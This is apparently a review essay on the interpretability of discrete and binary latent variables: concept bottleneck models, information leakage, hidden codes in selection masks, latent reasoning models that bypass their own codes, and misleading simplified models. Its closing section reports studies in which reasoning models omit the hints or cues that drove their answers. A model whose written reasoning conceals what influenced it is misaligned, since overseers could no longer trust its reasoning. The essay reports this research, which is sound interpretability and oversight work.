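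The closest recent experiment with human readers and binary variables used images. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier that learns its own concepts, each either on or off. Seventy-two people each answered 18 questions, half about this model and half about BotCL, an earlier model. They picked out the intruder, the one image of five that didn't belong, chose an image to complete a set, and named what a set had in common. People were up to 25 per cent more accurate at finding intruders and up to 64 per cent more accurate at completing sets with the new model than with BotCL. They also agreed more closely on what to name a concept.

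We cannot attribute this result to the binary values. When a concept is on, the model also passes along a vector of 128 continuous numbers with details about the concept. De Santis and colleagues added this vector because they expected binary values alone to lose too much information. The new model also had a different training objective. In addition, the experiment showed people the images with the highest continuous match to the concept, and typical images for which the concept was "on" might have been considerably less clear.

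### The missing comparison

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people to read two models that differ only in whether a latent variable is discrete. Quirke and colleagues came close when they set the strengths of active features to 1 and changed nothing else, but they used a language model as the reader. Paulo and Belrose found that Llama 3.1 and people mostly agreed on which features were clearer. In their intruder test, the model's scores for features had a correlation with human scores of 0.77 for the larger version of the model and 0.64 for a smaller one. The model and people might still disagree about a small difference between binary and graded features, especially in a different test.

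A proper experiment would train the same network twice with the same labels, rounding the variable in only one version. It would also need to separate the effect of the variable from that of the control people use to change it. In interactive reconstruction, people set discrete variables with buttons and continuous ones with sliders, so any advantage for discrete variables might come from the buttons. Giving some people a slider that stops at a few fixed points would help separate the two effects.

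### How many concepts people will read

There may be too many variables to read, even when each has a clear name and only two values. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that labels a picture as a bedroom, with an explanation that is a weighted sum of 37 concepts, from "bed" to "flower". Koh and colleagues' bird model uses 112 concepts.

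Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants online. Most saw ten pictures with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked each concept as present or absent. The computer used their answers to calculate scores for four possible scenes, and the participants then guessed which scene the model had chosen. A comparison group saw example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

| What people saw | Median time per picture | Present concepts recognised | Model's output predicted |
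|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

With longer lists of concepts, people spent more time on each picture but less on each concept, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts versus 2.2 with eight. They also missed more of the concepts that were present. The researchers had selected pictures for which the correct concepts gave the model's actual answer, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would have scored perfectly. But concepts gave people little or no advantage over example pictures, which took less time.

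This test is harder than ordinary use of a concept bottleneck model, which fills in the concepts itself, so a user could simply accept them. But a user who wants to correct the model has to check its concepts against the picture, and these participants often failed to see concepts that were present. Decision studies with concept displays, such as *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), examine what people do with the model's advice.

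Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked people what length of explanation they would prefer, telling them how many of the model's predictions each length explained correctly. Of those asked, 82 per cent preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 per cent preferred 64. The researchers recommend using fewer than 32. This limit is a rough guide, because they offered no option between 32 and 64, and recognition had already fallen at 16.

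Shorter explanations are not always better, though. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) measured how quickly people could work out a model's answer from a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the input. They compared this speed with measures of the tree's complexity, such as the number of branching points and the average number of steps to an answer. Which tree counted as simplest often depended on the measure, and the measure that seemed to best match people's speed varied with the dataset. They also mention an earlier case in which doctors preferred longer trees.

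Some models avoid long lists by keeping many concepts but using only a few for each picture. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, study models that do this with a binary switch for every concept. They warn that the usual measure of concept accuracy can hide mistakes. If five of 100 concepts are present in a picture, a model that marks all 100 absent is 95 per cent accurate. They therefore count how many of the switched-on concepts are really in the picture. In their tests, models often classified pictures well at the expense of this measure. A user of such a model would see a short list that included some wrong concepts.

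## Information that binary concepts omit or conceal

A user can check a concept against a picture, agree with the model about it, and still be misled about how the model reached its answer. This happens when the score behind the concept carries leakage, meaning information that the concept's name doesn't cover. Ragkousis and Parbhoo measure it as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the answer, c stands for the hard concepts (each 0 or 1), ĉ for the soft scores, and H for uncertainty in bits. H(y | c) is how uncertain the answer remains for someone who knows the hard concepts, and H(y | ĉ, c) is how uncertain it remains once that person also knows the exact scores. The difference is what the scores add. If the hard concepts leave one bit of uncertainty, as with a fair coin toss, and the scores remove 0.4 of it, the leakage is 0.4 bits.

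### How a score gives away the answer

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, explain leakage with points on a graph. The points form four clusters, centred at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the concept is whether a point belongs to one of the upper two. A network that learns this concept produces a score that rises with height. If the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−height)), the cluster centres look like this:

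| Height | Concept | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

The hard concept does not help predict the answer, because each of its values occurs equally often with both answers. But the soft score separates all four clusters. In Lockhart and colleagues' experiment, a simple classifier got 85.6 per cent of answers right from the soft scores and 49.5 per cent from the hard concepts.

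Nothing in the training encouraged this leak, because the network learned only the concept. The same thing happens with real images. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s, so the correct value of both concepts was always 0. A second network then used the first network's concept scores to predict whether each digit was odd or even. It would have been right about half the time if the scores carried no other information, but it was right 69 per cent of the time. The scores depend on how far a picture is from the boundary of each concept, which preserves a good deal of information about its shape.

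A useful score doesn't show that the concept is useful. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model whose score for "increase in tremors" strongly predicts Parkinson's disease. A doctor could not conclude from this that tremors and Parkinson's are strongly correlated in the data.

### When one concept carries another

The formula measures leakage across the concept layer as a whole, so it doesn't detect information that is in the wrong place within the layer. Suppose a model examines tumour biopsies and recommends a second test if the cells have irregular nuclei (c1) or if many of them are dividing (c2), so that y = c1 OR c2. The two hard concepts determine y, so H(y | c) is zero and the leakage is also zero, whatever the scores are.

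Now suppose the training put little weight on the concepts, and the score for irregular nuclei came out like this:

| Irregular nuclei | Many dividing cells | Score for irregular nuclei | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.4 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.9 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | Yes |

With a threshold of 0.5, this score always classifies the nuclei correctly. But the final predictor can recommend the test whenever the score is above 0.25, without using the other concept at all. For example, a pathologist might examine a slide with regular nuclei and many dividing cells. The model gives irregular nuclei a score of 0.4 and correctly recommends the test. The pathologist sees that the nuclei are regular and sets the score to 0. The model then no longer recommends the test, although nothing about the tumour justifies the change. Her correction is accurate, but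 it also removes the information about dividing cells that the score carried.

Measures that take one concept at a time do detect this. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leakage, in which a concept's score contains more information than the true concept does. In task leakage the extra information is about the answer, and in inter-concept leakage it is about another concept. If the two biopsy findings are independent and each is present in half of all slides, the truth about the nuclei provides 0.31 bits about the answer and none about dividing cells. The nuclei score provides 0.81 bits about the answer and 0.5 bits about dividing cells, so each kind of leakage is 0.5 bits.

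Such sums are easy with four possible cases, but with real networks, researchers can only estimate the quantities. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) proposes one way to do this. It describes leakage as a form of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a convenient pattern instead of the one its designers intended.

Real models can respond to corrections much as the biopsy model does. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested models on bird photographs and hospital records. When they replaced predicted concepts with true ones, models whose final predictor had learned from soft scores got worse, and these models still made mistakes after receiving every true concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that correcting several concepts can increase a standard model's errors. On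 a dataset of animals where no model leaked much, corrections worked about equally well for all of them. Leakage therefore helps predict how a model will respond to corrections, though Espinosa Zarlenga found important exceptions.

### Why models leak

One cause is weak supervision of the concepts. When designers train both parts of a model jointly, they minimise the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. Havasi and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for a bird model, which then identified the species in 82.1 per cent of the pictures but got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1 per cent. Getting every concept right is a strict standard, but with λ at 1 the model met it for 47.7 per cent of the pictures, while identifying the species in only 75.4 per cent.

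Missing concepts also encourage leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent numbers, in which the answer was yes if at least two were positive. Their model had concepts for the signs of the first two numbers only. Those signs agree half the time, which settles the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the third number, so hard concepts allow at most 75 per cent accuracy. The jointly trained soft model got more than 90 per cent with just two scores, so those scores must have contained information about the third number. Adding a spare, unlabelled slot didn't solve the problem, because the slot did not consistently pick up the missing sign across training runs.

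A final predictor that is too simple can have a similar effect. Suppose the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present, but the final predictor can only add the two scores and compare the total with a threshold. If the scores are 0s and 1s, no threshold works, because the total is 1 for "yes" and either 0 or 2 for "no". But if scores in between are allowed, the concept predictor could give both concepts 0.4 when neither is present and 0.55 when both are. When only one is present, it could give that one 0.99 and the other 0.4. The totals are then 0.8, 1.1 and 1.39, so a threshold of 1.2 separates "yes" from "no". Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so a user would find no mistake in the concepts.

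Some designs allow more leakage than others. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. In tests on pictures of a robot, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* found that these models retained more information about a fact that the concepts did not cover than either standard concept models or an ordinary network did.

### What hard concepts prevent

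Independent training and thresholding together prevent this kind of leakage by design. The concept predictor learns from pictures and concept labels. The final predictor learns from the true concept labels and never receives the first network's scores during training, so the two networks cannot learn a shared code. Thresholding then removes the differences between scores on the same side of 0.5. In the biopsy example, 0.1 and 0.4 both become 0, so the model has to use the concept of dividing cells.

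Havasi and colleagues use a variation on thresholding. Their hard model draws many sets of 0s and 1s according to the predicted probabilities and averages the resulting answers. The probabilities still influence the average, but the final predictor was trained only on true concepts, so it could not learn a code.

This hard model identified 79.5 per cent of the birds, compared with 82.7 per cent for the best soft one. Havasi and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the usual practice of predicting concepts separately. If a picture leaves it unclear whether an animal has fur or scales, the network may give each a probability of 0.5, and separate draws will sometimes produce an animal with both. When the network used its earlier concept predictions to make each new one, accuracy rose to 81.7 per cent. It also got all the concepts right for 81.4 per cent of the pictures, compared with at most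 48.1 per cent for the soft models. The comparison slightly favours the hard models, though, because their final predictor had an extra layer.

The uncertainty that a threshold discards can help predict the answer. In another of Lockhart and colleagues' artificial datasets, the concept could not be determined for any point with one of the two answers. Accuracy was 51.9 per cent with hard concepts and 99.7 per cent with soft ones.

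To fix this, Lockhart and colleagues run the concept network many times with random neurons switched off, threshold each output to 0 or 1, and average the results. This raised accuracy to 95.2 per cent. On the first dataset, where the concept was useless, accuracy stayed at 49.7 per cent, so the method preserved the network's uncertainty without leaking position. But Ragkousis and Parbhoo's formula does not distinguish this useful uncertainty from unrelated information encoded in the concept values. It counts both as leakage, because both add information about the answer that the hard concepts lack.

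Hard concepts can also support accurate predictions when they are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues defined each concept by whether a randomly weighted sum of an image's pixel values was below a random number. They used these concepts to predict whether digits were odd or even. Accuracy was 55.8 per cent with one concept and 78.3 per cent with 100. Each concept's value matched its definition, so calling this leakage would be a stretch. But good accuracy with many hard concepts is weak evidence that they are the right ones.

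### Missing concepts and side channels

A hard model cannot make up for missing concepts, so designers have a reason to add a side channel, a second path from the input to the final predictor that bypasses the named concepts. According to Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), a side channel improves performance when concepts are missing but also introduces leakage.

Havasi and colleagues added up to 100 binary variables that the model learns without labels. They also proposed a completeness score,

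C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x),

where x is the input. It is the share of the available information about the answer that the named concepts supply. A score of 1 means that the input adds nothing to the concepts, while a low score warns that the model needs its side channel. A user who wants an answer based on named concepts alone can replace the side channel with a guess made from those concepts. Corrections also remained effective. The learned variables may be uninterpretable, as Havasi and colleagues admit, even though each is only a 0 or a 1.

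Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable. He calls it benign if the extra information makes up for what the concepts lack and the model keeps the information about each concept in a known place, so that a correction changes only that concept. To encourage this, he penalizes wrong answers when all the named concepts have their true values.

He tested the idea on bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model with 500 unlabelled numbers beside the concepts identified 73.31 per cent of the birds, compared with 47.61 per cent for an independently trained model without them. The concept scores were almost equally good in both. He also listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in both models. On average, the two lists shared 4.31 inputs, about as many as the lists from two models that differed only in their random starting point. Without the new penalty, the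 average was only 2.01.

These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, since the leaky model was more accurate than the other model over the whole range of corrections. They are less convincing about readability. Five hundred small weights can add up to more than five large ones, and the 500 unlabelled numbers presumably account for most of the gain of almost 26 percentage points. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a non-leaky model with the same 22 concepts would explain no more while making more mistakes. That is fair if users know the explanation is partial, but the 22 scores alone do not show which answers depended on the other 500 numbers. He also accepts that leakage may raise legitimate safety concerns, such as reliance on misleading correlations, and does not try to refute them.

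### Private codes in binary variables

Thresholding gives much less protection when the two parts of a model train together. Six binary variables can carry any of 64 messages. If the training rewards only the final answer, the first network can work out the answer and send it as a pattern such as 010110, which the second network learns to decode. A reader who tries to name the variables one by one will then fail, even though each is clearly on or off. Training on concept labels restricts such codes, but if the penalty for wrong concepts is small, the model can learn to get some concepts wrong so that their variables can carry a message.

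Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found codes like this in binary masks, which mark each part of an input as shown or hidden. One network, the selector, receives the whole input and chooses the mask. Another, the predictor, gives an answer from the parts shown, and the user takes those parts as the reasons for the answer. A method called L2X trains the two networks together. In their experiment, L2X showed the predictor only one pixel of each handwritten digit, and the predictor still classified 96.0 per cent of the digits correctly.

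One pixel cannot contain that much evidence about a digit. The selector itself had in effect classified the digit and encoded its decision in the pixel's position. It might, for example, choose a pixel in one corner for every 3 and a pixel in another corner for every 7. A code for ten digits needs only ten positions, and the images have 784 pixels. Jethani and colleagues prove that the optimal selector shows at most one input feature if the input fully determines the answer, there are at least as many input features as possible answers, and the training penalises every extra feature shown.

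They detected the code by training a separate evaluator on pictures in which each pixel had a 50 per cent chance of being hidden. Because the masking was random, the evaluator could not learn what the positions meant, and its accuracy on L2X's chosen pixels was 11.4 per cent, close to guessing. A more common test, which trains a new predictor on the selected pixels, would have missed the problem because that predictor could learn the code.

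Training the predictor itself on random masks largely removed the code. This version, REAL-X, classified 93.8 per cent of digits correctly, and the evaluator classified 86.7 per cent correctly from REAL-X's selections. In a test on chest x-rays, two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X had an average rank of 3.57.

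A mask can also hide the most important input. Jethani and colleagues describe patients with chest pain, whose troponin blood test indicates whether the heart is injured. A heart scan may be the best guide to the risk of death if the result is abnormal, and a chest x-ray may be better if it is normal. A selector can use the troponin result to choose between the two images without showing the result itself. The predictor can infer the result from which image it receives, but the user sees only the chosen image and does not learn that the blood test mattered. In artificial data where one variable similarly determined which other inputs mattered, REAL-X always showed that variable, whereas the three jointly trained methods showed it between 24 and 62 per cent of the time.

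### A real bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that the standard design is at fault. Training requires each concept to be recoverable from its slot in the layer, but it doesn't stop the slot from containing other information. In principle, the slot for one concept could encode the entire picture.

The paper's remedy is a penalty on the difference between a slot's actual value and the value predicted from the concept alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. The model also adds random noise to each slot, which makes it harder to encode information in small deviations from the target. Corrections then have a clear meaning, because marking a concept absent moves its slot towards −3. In a standard model, complete certainty that a concept is absent would require a value of minus infinity, so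 designers substitute a low value from the range seen in the data.

To measure leakage, the paper left some known facts, such as an object's horizontal position, out of the concepts. It then estimated how much of the uncertainty about those facts the slots removed, beyond what the true concepts already explained. The table compares standard models with those trained under the strictest penalty.

| Pictures | Leakage, standard | Leakage, strict | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, strict |
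|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Computer-drawn shapes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Leakage is clearest in the robot pictures, where the task was to name an object's shape. The concepts were weak clues to the shape, yet the standard model was almost always right, so most of the information it used must have passed through the concept layer without belonging to any concept. The remedy achieved much less on the photographs, and it barely changed the leakage on CIFAR-10.

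The paper says that the loss of accuracy should not count against the method, because it reflects less use of unnamed information. This is a reasonable defence of the explanations, but few people would want a model that is wrong three times out of four. A mild penalty was a better compromise on the robot pictures, giving 92.7 per cent accuracy and 10.7 per cent leakage. Mild and medium penalties also gave the best results when the researchers corrected some of the concepts.

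Hard models did not score better than standard ones on this leakage measure, but the paper measured the hard models' slots before the threshold, so the result is not evidence against thresholding. On the robot pictures, the hard models' accuracy was about 24 per cent, which suggests that the threshold stopped the extra information from reaching the final predictor.

### Finding leakage with decision trees

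Ragkousis and Parbhoo try to show users where a model leaks and confine leakage to the cases that need it. They first train a decision tree on the true hard concepts. Each path through the tree is a series of yes-or-no questions and ends in a group of examples that the tree can't usefully split. They then adjust the concept predictor's scores so that, for instance, concepts with a score of 0.7 are present about 70 per cent of the time. Finally, they test whether the scores of the concepts already used on a path can split its final group. The new tree has the same minimum group size as the old one, so any further split must come from the extra information in the scores.

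The reduction in uncertainty from such a split is their estimate of the leakage. Suppose a final group contains 20 pictures of a 6 and 20 of an 8, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. If splitting at a score of 0.7 for "thick" produces one group with 18 sixes and 2 eights and another with 2 sixes and 18 eights, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the leakage is 0.53 bits. The user can see the extra rule in the tree and tell which pictures it affects. In groups where no such split exists, the model uses only the hard concepts.

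This is more informative than a single leakage figure for the whole model, but a tree that tests one score at a time may miss some codes. Havasi and colleagues give the example of a network that scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and "tail" slightly above "fur" for dogs, although both animals have fur and tails. A final predictor can separate cats from dogs by comparing the two scores. If the scores vary from picture to picture, no single cutoff on either score will separate the animals, and the tree would need many small splits to approximate the comparison. If the minimum group size prevents those splits, the tree would underestimate the leakage.

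## Tests of whether the readable variables account for the model's behaviour

A model may not use a variable even if the variable has a clear name and carries no hidden information. Researchers have two main ways to test whether it does. They can change the variable and check whether the output changes accordingly. When Tamkin and colleagues swapped the codes for one state with those for another, the network's prediction changed to match the new state. Researchers can also build a simplified copy of the model from the parts they think they understand, and check whether the copy predicts the original's output on unfamiliar inputs.

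### Swapping and deleting latent reasoning

Language models usually solve arithmetic problems better if they write out the steps first, but writing takes time. Latent reasoning models replace the written steps with a short series of internal states. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two of these models in *CALR*. Both learn their states from pictures of written-out solutions. Render-of-Thought (RoT) uses 32 continuous vectors, while Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR), the model described in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, uses about six codes from a codebook of 10,000. Both models also have access to the question when they produce an answer.

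Wei and colleagues took 300 grade-school word problems and altered the states in four ways without changing the question. They swapped in the states from another problem, gave every problem the same states, replaced the states with random vectors of similar size, or deleted them. They also tested removing the question and keeping the states. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including those of CALR, a continuous model they designed.

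| Change | RoT (continuous) | DLR (discrete) | CALR (continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 53 | 64.3 |
| States from another problem | 42 | 53 | 1.4 |
| Same states for every problem | 43 | 53 | 1.1 |
| Random states | 1 | 52 | 1.7 |
| States deleted | 1 | 51 | 0.8 |
| Question removed | 2 | 1 | 61.9 |

No change to DLR's codes affected its accuracy much. The largest drop was two percentage points, or six problems out of 300. The codes had some effect, since 7 per cent of the answers changed when the codes came from another problem, but the model evidently worked out most of its answers from the question.

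It did so even though the codes contained relevant information. Wei and colleagues turned the codes back into text with a decoder that never received the question. On average, the text included 53 per cent of the arithmetic steps in the correct solution, compared with 13 per cent of the steps in the solution to a different problem. The answer did not come from those steps, but a person reading the text would naturally assume that it did, because they would see part of a sensible solution to the right problem, often followed by the right answer.

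RoT needs its states to answer correctly, but its answers rarely depend on which problem the states came from. Its accuracy fell to 1 per cent when the states were random or missing, yet replacing them with another problem's states left 98 per cent of answers unchanged. The decoder also recovered only about 1 per cent of the steps from the states.

Deletion is a crude test, because it can break a model for reasons unrelated to what the variable represents. Used alone, it would have led to the conclusion that RoT does its reasoning in these states. RoT gets 1 per cent of such problems right after deletion, whereas the same base model, trained to answer without intermediate steps, gets 26.2 per cent. The gap is so large that RoT was probably failing to cope with an input format it had never met in training. Substituting states from another problem keeps the format familiar, so it is a better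 test of whether the content matters.

Measures that take less work than interventions would also have been misleading. While producing its answer, RoT directed 33 per cent of its attention to the states and 51 per cent to the question. Measured by gradients, its answer was also slightly more sensitive to tiny changes in the states than in the question. Both results make the states look important, although their content hardly mattered.

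The result for DLR may not apply to the original model, because Wei and colleagues tested their own reproduction, which had gone through supervised training but not the reinforcement learning that followed in the original. That later stage raised DLR's published accuracy from 48.0 to 63.3 per cent. It includes a reward for codes whose decoded text leads a separate language model to the right answer, but this doesn't require DLR's own answer to depend on the codes. Nobody appears to have tested whether the fully trained model uses them.

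### Why a model can ignore its own codes

Wei and colleagues blame both failures on what the training rewards. In simplified form, these models minimise

L = −log p(y | x, z) + λR(z, c),

where x is the question, z the states, y the correct answer and c a written solution. The first term is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. R is small when the states match or reproduce the written solution. A model can make R small by storing the solution in z, and make the first term small by working out y from x alone. Nothing in the formula requires the answer to depend on z.

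The question is therefore a side channel that lets information bypass the codes. A finite codebook limits how much information z can carry, but it does not determine whether the model uses that information. A concept bottleneck model has no such side channel around its concepts.

The decoder that makes DLR readable also cannot show whether the model's answer came from the information in the codes. It learns to translate the codes behind a stop-gradient, which prevents its training from altering the language model. This is sensible if the aim is to read the codes without disturbing them, but good decoded text then shows only that the codes contain the information.

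The reproduction still got 51 per cent of its 300 problems right after Wei and colleagues deleted the codes. This weakens one apparent reason to think the codes help the model answer, which is that DLR without reinforcement learning got 48.0 per cent of problems right in the published results, compared with 26.2 per cent for the same base model trained to answer immediately. A likely explanation for both results is that learning to produce the codes made the network better at arithmetic, so that it no longer needed them when answering.

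Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found something similar in two other continuous models, Coconut and CODI. On two sets of logic puzzles, skipping the latent reasoning entirely almost never changed the answer. They then trained models that could answer either with or without latent reasoning, so that both modes had the same training data. On the logic puzzles, the two modes scored within 0.4 percentage points of each other.

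On arithmetic, by contrast, the models did need their latent states, and the states were often readable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each state into the words and numbers it most resembled, then searched these for a complete correct solution. They found one for 65 to 93 per cent of correct answers, depending on the model. Solutions to other problems turned up only 2 to 8 per cent of the time, even with five chances each. However, the search could also use numbers from the question. Without them, it found a correct solution for between 8 and 17 per cent of correct answers in three of the four models.

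Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded step changed accordingly. In the most readable model, a full chain of steps passed all three of these checks for 67 per cent of correct answers. This is a good test of whether the states depend on the question, but it doesn't show that the model uses those states to reach its answer. DLR's codes might well pass the same test. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe their evidence as correlational and say they do not claim that the model uses the steps they found.

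### Predicting a new answer

Wei and colleagues designed CALR to prevent the model from bypassing its states. During training, a separate reader has to produce the answer from the states without seeing the question, so the states must contain the information needed to answer it. The training worked. Replacing the states with those from another problem, with the question still available, cut accuracy from 64.3 to 1.4 per cent, while removing the question lowered it by only 2.4 percentage points. The decoded text contained 74 per cent of the right problem's steps and 7 per cent of another's. CALR's states are continuous, so states can be decodable and important to the answer without being discrete. The same training might work with discrete codes.

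Their best test checks for a specific new answer. Suppose that in one problem someone has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 2 pens, so the intermediate number is 12 and the answer is 10. In another, someone has 5 bags of 3 apples and eats 5 apples, so the intermediate number is 15 and the answer is again 10. If the model calculates with the intermediate number, putting the apple problem's state into the pen problem should produce 15 − 2 = 13, which is not the answer to either problem.

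CALR produces its 32 states in four blocks of eight. Wei and colleagues replaced the second block with the one from the other problem and let the model generate the third and fourth again. They then gave the reader the original first and second blocks with the new third and fourth. In two sets of 120 problems, the reader gave the predicted answer 75 and 80 per cent of the time. When they changed the second block only for the reader, leaving the later blocks unchanged, it gave the predicted answer 0.8 per cent of the time. The intermediate number therefore affects the answer by changing the later states.

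Another test used blocks from problems with the same intermediate number but a different final answer. The model kept its original answer 87.5 and 82.5 per cent of the time, at least as often as when the block was replaced with itself. This rules out the block simply carrying the other problem's answer. It's hard to see why a model would answer 13 unless it had used the 15, whereas a drop in accuracy can have many causes.

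### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Interventions establish what a variable does on the inputs researchers tried, but people often want an explanation so that they can predict what the model will do on untried inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well simplified copies of a model predict its behaviour on such inputs.

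The first experiment used strings of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. After "( [ ] { }", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")". Small two-layer transformers were trained on 200,000 strings and tested on closing brackets at least ten positions away from their partners. The models were almost perfect on familiar patterns of opening and closing, even with different types of bracket, and on new patterns. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, their accuracy was about 75 per cent.

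The second layer has one attention head, which looks back for the matching bracket. The head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each earlier one, and it attends most to the positions whose keys best fit the query. Friedman and colleagues simplified this process in three ways. Clustering sorts the keys and queries into groups and replaces each vector with the centre of its group, which amounts to attaching a codebook after training. Dimensionality reduction keeps only the directions in which the vectors vary most. One-hot attention makes the head attend only to the best-fitting position.

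In the simplified version with 16 clusters, the queries fall into groups by nesting depth, and the nearest group of keys usually has the same depth. This suggests that the head attends to the most recent bracket at the current depth, which is how a person might program it.

On familiar patterns, a copy that kept only four of the 32 dimensions matched nearly 100 per cent of the original's predictions. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the copy's predictions differed considerably from it. Clustering had the same problem. Even a copy with eight dimensions did badly on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly. Someone who relied on these copies would have underestimated what the model could do.

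When the copies attended to the wrong position, it tended to be an even number of places from the right one. This suggests that they had kept whether the depth was odd or even but lost some of the finer detail. Knowing whether the depth is odd or even is often enough to find the right bracket in a short, familiar string, but the harder strings require the exact depth. Friedman and colleagues had also worked out the clusters and directions from 1,000 training strings, so the copies could easily have lost anything that mattered only for unusual strings.

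One-hot attention had the opposite problem. It matched the original model well on new patterns but was slightly more accurate than the original on the deeper strings. On those strings, the original sometimes attends most to the right bracket but gives the others enough attention to cause a wrong answer. One-hot attention removes this secondary attention, which prevents the error. Like a threshold on a concept score, it discards differences of degree, which here makes the original model look more reliable than it is.

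Friedman and colleagues also found gaps in more realistic data. They trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time by reducing its dimensions. Where the original model's predictions were correct, the simplified version agreed with them more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data. The average difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification.

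The size of the gap depended on the task, and it was largest for a head that copies names from earlier in the function. When they kept 16 of its 64 dimensions, agreement on repeated words was 75 per cent for Java and as low as 61 per cent for the unfamiliar languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and standard keywords, which the model can probably predict from the characters nearby. They found no clear gap for Java functions with deeper nesting than those in training. They suggest that code written by people contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

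Testing an explanation on unfamiliar inputs does not always reveal its flaws, and an explanation that holds for one kind of unfamiliar input may fail on another. The experiments used only small models and simplified one component at a time. Friedman and colleagues think that simplifying several components together might make the gaps larger.

A network trained with a codebook avoids part of this problem because it computes with the codes themselves, so there is no separate copy to diverge. But people still describe each code from the examples they have seen. A name chosen from Java examples alone may not fit what the code does in PHP. The name is also a simplification and needs the same test on unfamiliar inputs.

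### Written reasoning as a discrete variable

The most readable latent variable is the text that a language model writes before answering. Its tokens come from a finite vocabulary, so the text is a sequence of discrete choices. If z is a reasoning text,

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z),

where the sum covers every text the model could write. A user reads only one of them. The answer also depends directly on the question x, so the model can bypass the text as DLR bypassed its codes.

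The reasoning text often omits what influenced the answer. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), Gema, Rajani and colleagues gave 15 models cues about users' preferences, such as their politics. When an answer followed the cue, every model was less likely to record the decision to follow it if the cue came from a tool, such as an email search, than if it came from the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

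Faithfulness scores depend on which classifier assigns them. In *Lie to Me* (2026), two automatic classifiers rated the same reasoning 69.7 and 82.6 per cent faithful. No leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

Even a complete text would not show which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's effect by rerunning a model many times from that step. Two steps that mentioned a possible mistake looked equally important, but one had no effect, while the other raised the probability of the model's final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. Language models that judged the steps by reading them scored far below the achievable maximum.

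A model's written steps can also be invalid when its answer is correct, especially on unfamiliar problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), the share of correct answers with invalid written steps rose from 0.5 to 31.6 per cent as problems required longer reasoning than those in training.

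## Experiments on trust in models with readable variables

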